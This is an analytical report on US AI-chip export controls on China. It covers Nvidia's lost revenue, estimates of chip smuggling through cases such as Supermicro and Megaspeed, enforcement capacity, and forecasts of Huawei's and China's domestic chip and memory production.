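Dossier treats rare earths as a model for what Huang wants to do with chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said China's control of rare earth exports gives it enormous leverage over the United States. The example shows that a supplier can gain power from its customers' dependence. But Western governments let their companies rely on Chinese rare earths for decades before they saw the danger, whereas Beijing is already limiting purchases of American chips.

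### Lost sales and slow licences

When BIS began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had promised to buy. Its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, according to a second VectorShift summary. Nvidia recovered a little by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, as NVIDIA (2025) reported in its results.

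Nvidia has grown quickly anyway. It reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, and left Chinese sales of data-centre compute out of its next forecast. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Even if Nvidia won all of it, that would be about 13% of the company's annual revenue at the July quarter's rate.

Not all of the revenue from selling to China would be extra, either. In November 2025 Nvidia's cloud customers had sold out of computing capacity, and memory and foundry capacity were both limiting supply. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell the chips it can't sell to China to someone else. Export controls would cost it much more revenue if the shortage ended.

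Other companies have fewer alternatives. US toolmakers cited by CSIS said that Chinese chipmakers were replacing American equipment, leaving the toolmakers' sales growth in China well below what it would otherwise have been. "Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling" (Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider group of US suppliers, those whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study found no sign that they had replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries. Because share prices reflect investors' expectations, the $130 billion doesn't measure lost sales.

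Licensing can also delay sales that Washington has approved. By late August 2025 several Chinese customers had licences for H20s, but Nvidia had shipped none under them, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). US officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue but hadn't published a rule requiring it. President Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025, but deliveries were negligible seven months later. The chip aged during that delay, which Beijing partly caused.

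### A short list that rarely changes

Esposito and Sergi take a middle position. They doubt that the United States can keep the best chips from China indefinitely, and would aim for a lead that lasts long enough for American companies and alliances to build other strengths. They want selective controls, agreed with Japan and the Netherlands, and steady public funding for domestic research.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are the easiest to agree on. Sanders considers tighter equipment controls the most important step, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that such controls were crucial to keeping the US lead. Rasser would set a performance limit for chips and sell nothing above it to countries of concern, whatever the buyer promised. The SAFE Chips Act, another bill in Congress, would keep existing chip restrictions in place for 30 months.

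Nvidia has moved some way towards this position. It now says Congress and the administration should decide which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern, and should adjust the limits as technology advances. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to set the limits.

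BIS could keep its policy stable by promising that China may buy chips a set number of generations behind the best on sale. A fixed performance limit would cover more ordinary products every year. Companies and allies could plan around the promise, although Washington would have less to offer in trade talks. Even a short list of controlled items could cause a dispute with the Dutch if it included the older lithography machines that ASML sells to China.

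Huang's resignation and reinstatement in November 2026, amid questions about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, gave politicians in both parties another reason to demand stricter controls. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said she was working to pass restrictions this year like those Nvidia had lobbied out of the last defence bill.

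## How much hardware leaks through dispersed channels

Some critics of chip controls say China gets the chips anyway, while Nvidia has called the known diversion negligible. Nobody has a count, because successful smuggling goes unreported. Researchers estimate the total from the cases that police and journalists have uncovered, plus an allowance for undetected ones.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

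### Counting at both ends of the trade

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI modelled each step separately, which gave it two estimates of how many chips are smuggled.

Epoch AI's diversion model starts from alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, discounts cases with weaker evidence, and subtracts about another fifth to account for inaccurate reports. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light.

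A rough version of this calculation uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases. Suppose three-quarters of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, along with half the missing chips in the Megaspeed case and all the chips in the smaller cases. That makes 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after the discount for inaccurate reports:

Total smuggled = 153,000 ÷ detection rate

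| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10% and 80% (a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%), and that uncertainty alone can account for nearly the whole interval. The median detection rate of 25% draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

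The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with the rest going straight to users. Taking the middle of each range on a multiplicative scale gives:

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips in 2024

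The full model gives a higher figure because a few very large sellers can raise the total a lot. Its median for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the models by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion model. Both models include some very high values, which pull the averages up, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure despite the weighting.

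Averaging also narrows the interval, which is appropriate if the two models' errors are unrelated. But several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both models rely heavily on the same kind of investigative reporting, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Earlier estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

Smuggling seems to have grown quickly after BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023. Allen told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the tighter rules. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

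Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the main estimate for 2024, in a paper for CNAS, the Center for a New American Security. They found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, or several may advertise the same chips, so Grunewald and Fist combined the listings with other reporting. Their median was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on this work to estimate 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

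| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's median is 23% higher than the earlier estimates in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents. About half of the gap in H100-equivalents therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS method.

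Customs records are a more independent check. In a September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importers have less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, because selling US-controlled chips is legal in China.

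At $25,000 each, the $3.2 billion gap would cover about 128,000 H100s, or about 180,000 H100-equivalents with the mix of chips in the Supermicro case. Malaysia alone could then account for a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. But countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as different treatment of goods in transit, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. The gap supports the view that smuggling is large, but it is a poor basis for estimating the total.

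Even 480,000 H100-equivalents a year is less than a quarter of the compute in the H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026. Smuggled chips also sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. The controls therefore seem to have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, despite the leaks.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases dominate Epoch AI's list of allegations:

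| Case | H100-equivalents | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no charges |
| All others | About 30,000 | Mixed |

Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89%.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro: co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Steven Chang and a contractor, Willy Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the group diverted large numbers of them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

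Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

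The Megaspeed figure rests on weaker evidence. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only 86,000. Epoch AI counts the difference, 50,000 chips, as allegedly missing. Some of them could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, so in Epoch AI's model the number that went to China ranges from zero to all 50,000.

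Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that an internal Nvidia review found no evidence of diversion. The Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai might now be physical evidence to the contrary. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents link it to a site associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. But the rack held 72 chips, and it is weak evidence about the other 50,000.

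Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Aivres, another server maker, and directly from Nvidia. Megaspeed also appears to be a different company from the buyer in the Supermicro indictment, according to Epoch AI. If so, Epoch AI hasn't counted the same chips twice, and stopping one buyer's supply wouldn't have stopped the other's. Supplying Megaspeed isn't evidence that Aivres knew of any diversion.

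The best-established amount is small by comparison. Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving $160 million of chips. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (Covering Katy News) reports that about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI puts this at 1,776 chips, less than 1% of its list.

### Whether large schemes carry most of the flow

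The 89% figure covers only the cases that came to light, so it may overstate both the share of smuggled chips that a few large buyers handle and the case for governments to concentrate on those buyers. A company that imports billions of dollars of servers attracts attention from suppliers, journalists and customs officers, while one that imports 50 chips may attract none.

Suppose investigators detect half of the compute moved by schemes as large as these two. The share that large schemes really carry depends on how much of the smaller trade they also detect:

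| Detection rate for smaller schemes | Large schemes | Smaller schemes | Share moved by large schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 504,000 | 60,000 | 89% |
| 10% | 504,000 | 300,000 | 63% |
| 6% | 504,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 504,000 | 1,500,000 | 25% |

The first three totals fall within Epoch AI's overall interval, but the last, about 2 million, is well above it. Large schemes could therefore account for only half the flow, though a much smaller share would be harder to reconcile with the evidence. The result also doesn't depend on Megaspeed, because if none of its chips went to China, the Supermicro case alone would make up 82% of the remaining list.

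The resale market in China looks much more dispersed. Journalists in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, many with only dozens of chips. But small shops can all buy from the same wholesaler. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were on the market during three months in 2025 when the United States had blocked H20 sales, and a single seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million. Supermicro servers were popular there, though Epoch AI can't tell how many came from the scheme in the indictment.

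Small purchases are part of the trade. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips that the available records mention explicitly.

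### Inspectors, police and penalties

BIS has limited staff for this work. The $450 million requested for 2027 would pay for 1,875 people at the bureau's average cost per employee, if BIS spent nothing on computers, travel or offices. Those employees would also have to enforce controls on many other products. The request is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

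End-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that it still has the goods, are one of BIS's main tools abroad, but they can fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the group prepared non-working replica servers for a company audit in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counts boxes could miss the replicas, while one who tests a random sample of the machines would have a better chance of finding them. The inspection still helped investigators, because the false statements to the visiting officer became part of the case against Sun.

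The Megaspeed case shows that detecting a suspicious buyer isn't always the main problem. According to the official timeline in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce Department monitoring identified suspicious activity in 2024, and BIS agents visited the company with Singapore police in June 2025. The US government had still announced no charges when it confirmed the criminal investigation in November 2026.

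Police and customs officers in other countries can act where BIS has no power to make arrests. Singapore arrested nine people in 2025 and charged three of them in a $390 million fraud case, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. Taiwan indicted nine people over the smuggling of Nvidia B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

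Malaysia has required permits for exports and transit of advanced US chips since July 2025, but the government says it lacks specific laws against physical re-exports, according to The Rakyat Post. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 more in October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts seizures linked to the same suspected network at over $25 million. These seizures are useful, but their value is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap in the 2024–25 trade records.

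US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. Conspiring to break export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department says its fines have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. But the process is slow. Prosecutors date the Supermicro scheme to around October 2023, and a judge won't sentence Sun until September 2027.

A fine has to be very large to make smuggling unprofitable. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and resells them for $150 million, the low end of Epoch AI's markup. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the average profit falls to zero only when a smuggler who is caught loses the $50 million gain and pays another $150 million:

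0.75 × $50 million = 0.25 × $150 million

If the chance of being caught is 50%, an extra penalty of $50 million is enough. This calculation doesn't include the threat of prison, which adds a deterrent only for people the police can arrest.

### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is meant to raise the detection rate by rewarding people who report smuggling. An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10–30% of the money collected.

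The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days after enactment to open a secure reporting platform and 60 days to start a formal investigation of each credible report. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against staff who report violations. Dakota War College's *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips into China* says the sponsors modelled the reporting programme on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The House still has to vote, and the bill isn't among the three that Eastland names as part of the defence package.

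Rewards for informants seem well suited to large schemes, which need sales staff, warehouse workers, engineers and accountants. Any of them might know that servers aren't at the location listed in the paperwork, and a large server maker can pay a substantial fine. The incentive to report a shell company is weaker. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the prosecutor describing Hao Global as having "virtually no assets or resources". An informant who exposed such a company might receive very little, because the reward would be a percentage of the money collected.

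The bill also provides no new funding. Fines would pay for the programme, so BIS would have to investigate more reports with its existing staff, at least until the fines came in. US protection against retaliation may also do little for a warehouse worker in Malaysia or Thailand, where much of the evidence is likely to be.

### When one reseller closes

Whether enforcement reduces smuggling depends on how easily smugglers can find another route. The Megaspeed case suggests that a ban on one company can fail quickly. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed. If the report is right, the ban failed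 partly because it was not applied to the whole corporate group, a gap that ownership checks could have prevented.

Arrests of other smugglers don't always deter people. Liaw and his associates allegedly messaged each other news of chip-smuggling cases and kept smuggling, according to a March article on the Supermicro indictment (Fortune, 2026). Malaysian customs officers suspect that the network behind the June shipment tried again in October, after losing 72 servers.

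Still, a large scheme is harder to replace than a small one. Replacing the 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Supermicro case would take 79 companies that each moved as much as Hao Global. Each would need a supplier, a plausible reason to buy the chips and a way of getting them to China. A single new buyer could replace that volume but would have to persuade a server maker to sell it billions of dollars of scarce hardware. Server makers and Nvidia can therefore make rerouting much harder by investigating new customers whose orders grow suddenly.

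Prices could show whether the total flow is falling. H200 server prices in China had tripled by October 2026, which is consistent with a drop in smuggling after the Supermicro arrests, but Beijing was also holding back legal imports and AI companies everywhere were short of chips. Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may have reduced diversion, but it does not yet have an estimate for 2026.

If a government wants to preserve a lead in compute, cutting off the largest buyers is worthwhile even if half of their trade moves elsewhere. It would do much less to stop military research. C4ADS's study found purchases of 56 chips, enough to fill only seven servers, and most of the institutions that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

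## How fast China can replace what it is denied

Chokepoint controls would lose most of their value if Chinese companies could soon make enough good AI chips of their own. The world would then have two supply chains, one of them largely beyond the reach of US law. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the calculating, as well as memory and packaging, and its buyers need software. China is much further along with some of these than with others.

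### Logic dies

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (Tom's Hardware). Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. N+3 is still an improvement on SMIC's earlier work. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that its circuits were denser than those in earlier SMIC chips, but that it was much less efficient than foreign rivals (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

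Large dies are harder to make than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work:

Yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, and the formula gives yields of 18% and 35% respectively. SMIC would therefore get roughly 14 working dies per wafer for the 910C and 50 for the 950, which is probably why Huawei shrank the dies.

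At 50 working dies per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's AI chips would take about 8% of that.

Others think logic dies are scarcer. Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that SMIC is expanding slowly, largely because it struggles to get advanced tools. Both views could be right. SMIC has enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips, but would have to divert some from phone chips or from Huawei's smaller rivals.

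### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT is China's main hope for domestic HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making HBM3E, an advanced type, in small quantities. Two months later, it planned to go ahead with production although only 20–30% of its output worked (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. CXMT's samples also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*).

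Memory stacks have low yields partly because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose a stack has eight layers, each with the same chance of working:

| Chance that each layer works | Chance that the stack works |
|---|---|
| 84% | 25% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95.6% | 70% |

CXMT's process may therefore be closer to SK Hynix's than it looks from their yields. If CXMT raised the yield of each layer by a few percentage points, it would get far more usable memory from the same wafers.

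CXMT also has a commercial reason not to switch wafers to HBM too quickly, because it made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there.

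### Packaging, performance and software

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged foreign companies' chips for decades, and Huawei's plans rely heavily on that experience. Huawei aims to double performance in each of the next two Ascend generations, a fourfold increase by late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, so most of the remaining gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. Each added part increases the risk of ruining an expensive package.

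Huawei is also starting to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is using a partial version in a 2026 phone chip and plans to bring it to its Ascend chips in 2030. The two layers need very dense connections, which manufacturers make by hybrid bonding. Most hybrid bonding machines are not under export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. A government looking for a new chokepoint might start with these machines, although the Chinese toolmaker Naura announced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

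For now, Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip for 2026, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so the benefit depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

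Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models on Western hardware. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

Running finished models is easier than training them. According to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users, but has no current plans to train models on them. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is right, the software problem is more a matter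 of cost and effort than a barrier.

### The scarcest input

A factory can't use a spare logic die to replace a missing memory stack. The input that runs out first therefore sets the number of chips:

Finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (working stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Take an invented year in which SMIC makes 4 million working dies and CXMT starts 12 million memory stacks, of which 25% work. Each chip needs two dies and four stacks, as the 950DT does, and 80% survive packaging:

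| Case | Chips the dies could supply | Chips the memory could supply | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000,000 | 750,000 | 600,000 |
| Twice as many dies | 4,000,000 | 750,000 | 600,000 |
| Memory yield of 50% | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Memory yield of 75% | 2,000,000 | 2,250,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Eight stacks per chip | 2,000,000 | 375,000 | 300,000 |

At the starting point, memory limits output, so doubling the memory yield would double output, but doubling the number of logic dies alone would not raise it. At a yield of 75%, the dies become the limit. A control on logic dies would therefore have no immediate effect, but it would matter once CXMT's yield improved.

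In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

They also predicted that Huawei wouldn't reach a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but Huawei found a way to use less of it. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR, designed for the part of a model's work that needs the least memory bandwidth, uses something closer to ordinary phone memory. Huawei calls it HBM, but a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so this is a partial substitute, but Huawei can make many more of these chips.

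### Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei

In its 2026 study of Huawei's plans to 2031, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support. For 2026 it arrived at a median of 1.5 million. The last column below counts each 950 as about half an H100 and each 910C as 79% of one:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
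| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's share is less than 4%. Even at the extremes of the study's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6%. Chinese HBM accounts for about a seventh of Huawei's total, and the stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year.

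For later years, Epoch AI modelled how many AI chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028, the estimate is just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers and estimated how much usable memory they would yield. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of this memory in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028, and that XMC would add a tenth as much, all for Huawei. It then divided Huawei's total by the memory in each planned chip to get the number of chips.

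The gap changes in kind during those years:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined advantage in compute | about 200× | about 100× |

In this forecast, CXMT mostly solves the memory shortage, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still falls far short. Huawei does better if output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters for running models. On that measure, its output reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

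The forecast is sensitive to assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by 75%. The smuggling figure is speculative, because it comes from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

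Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. But in September Huawei said the Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to ServerNews. An early launch could shorten the lag, though it wouldn't give Huawei more memory.

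The years after 2028 are much harder to forecast. In an optimistic scenario, China increases its HBM wafer output 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but at least twice the about 6 million that ChinaTalk's November model implies for all of China's compute.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from this year's level would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making now. CFR must be starting from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output.

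### Millions of dies, fewer chips

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) seem to reach a very different conclusion in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). They expect China's DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026.

Their calculation starts with the roughly 90 immersion DUV machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024. Running all year at 275 wafers an hour, each could make about 2.4 million exposures. A 7-nanometre wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of them need two to four exposures. At about 100 exposures per wafer:

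90 × 2,400,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year

This is an upper limit, since machines stop for repairs and a factory needs many other tools. It is also three times SMIC's estimated capacity. But even a tenth of it would be enough for about 10 million working dies the size of the Ascend 950's.

The AEI report's forecast is in dies, while Epoch AI's is in chips. The AEI report puts Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need at least 3 million dies, so its forecast is the higher of the two. Neither forecast puts China close to American output, and Fedasiuk and Torres put China's capacity at 1–2% of that of the US-led chip industry.

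Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic the most consequential bottleneck, while Epoch AI's study points to memory. The evidence for 2026 favours Epoch AI. So a ban on new DUV machines, such as the one in the MATCH Act, would probably do little to reduce Huawei's output right away. It would matter more towards 2028, when Huawei will need larger dies and more of them to make use of its extra memory.

### The data centre at Horinger

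Satellite images offer a check on these forecasts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the computing power of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers estimated the site's power by counting and measuring its cooling units and calculating how much heat they could remove. They then inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Their power estimate of 286 megawatts, which includes a building not yet in use, falls between the capacities of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and the substation (304 megawatts).

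The power estimate is therefore fairly solid, but satellite images can't show the chips themselves. Horinger's compute doubled between May and August 2026, though Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The site is weak evidence of what China can make alone, because Huawei built many of its 910Cs with TSMC dies and South Korean memory. A building due in early 2028, which is expected to use the Ascend 950, will be a better test.

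### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it on

The evidence on China shows that export controls can make a country more eager to replace foreign technology while also making it harder to do so.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, cites a 2015 government roadmap that already called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. It finds that China made its greatest progress in solar cells and electric vehicles, industries with no export controls. Solar is a useful comparison because some of its manufacturing equipment is similar to chipmaking equipment, and Naura makes both. China now dominates the market for solar manufacturing tools, though it was never cut off from them. But chipmaking tools are far more complex, so the comparison doesn't show that controls held China back in chips.

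Research spending also suggests that the controls did not cause the boom. At the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, it was growing very quickly before the controls and has grown somewhat more slowly since 2021. However, the figures leave out Huawei's own toolmaking companies, and Chinese factories were also buying foreign machines early, which may have reduced demand for domestic ones.

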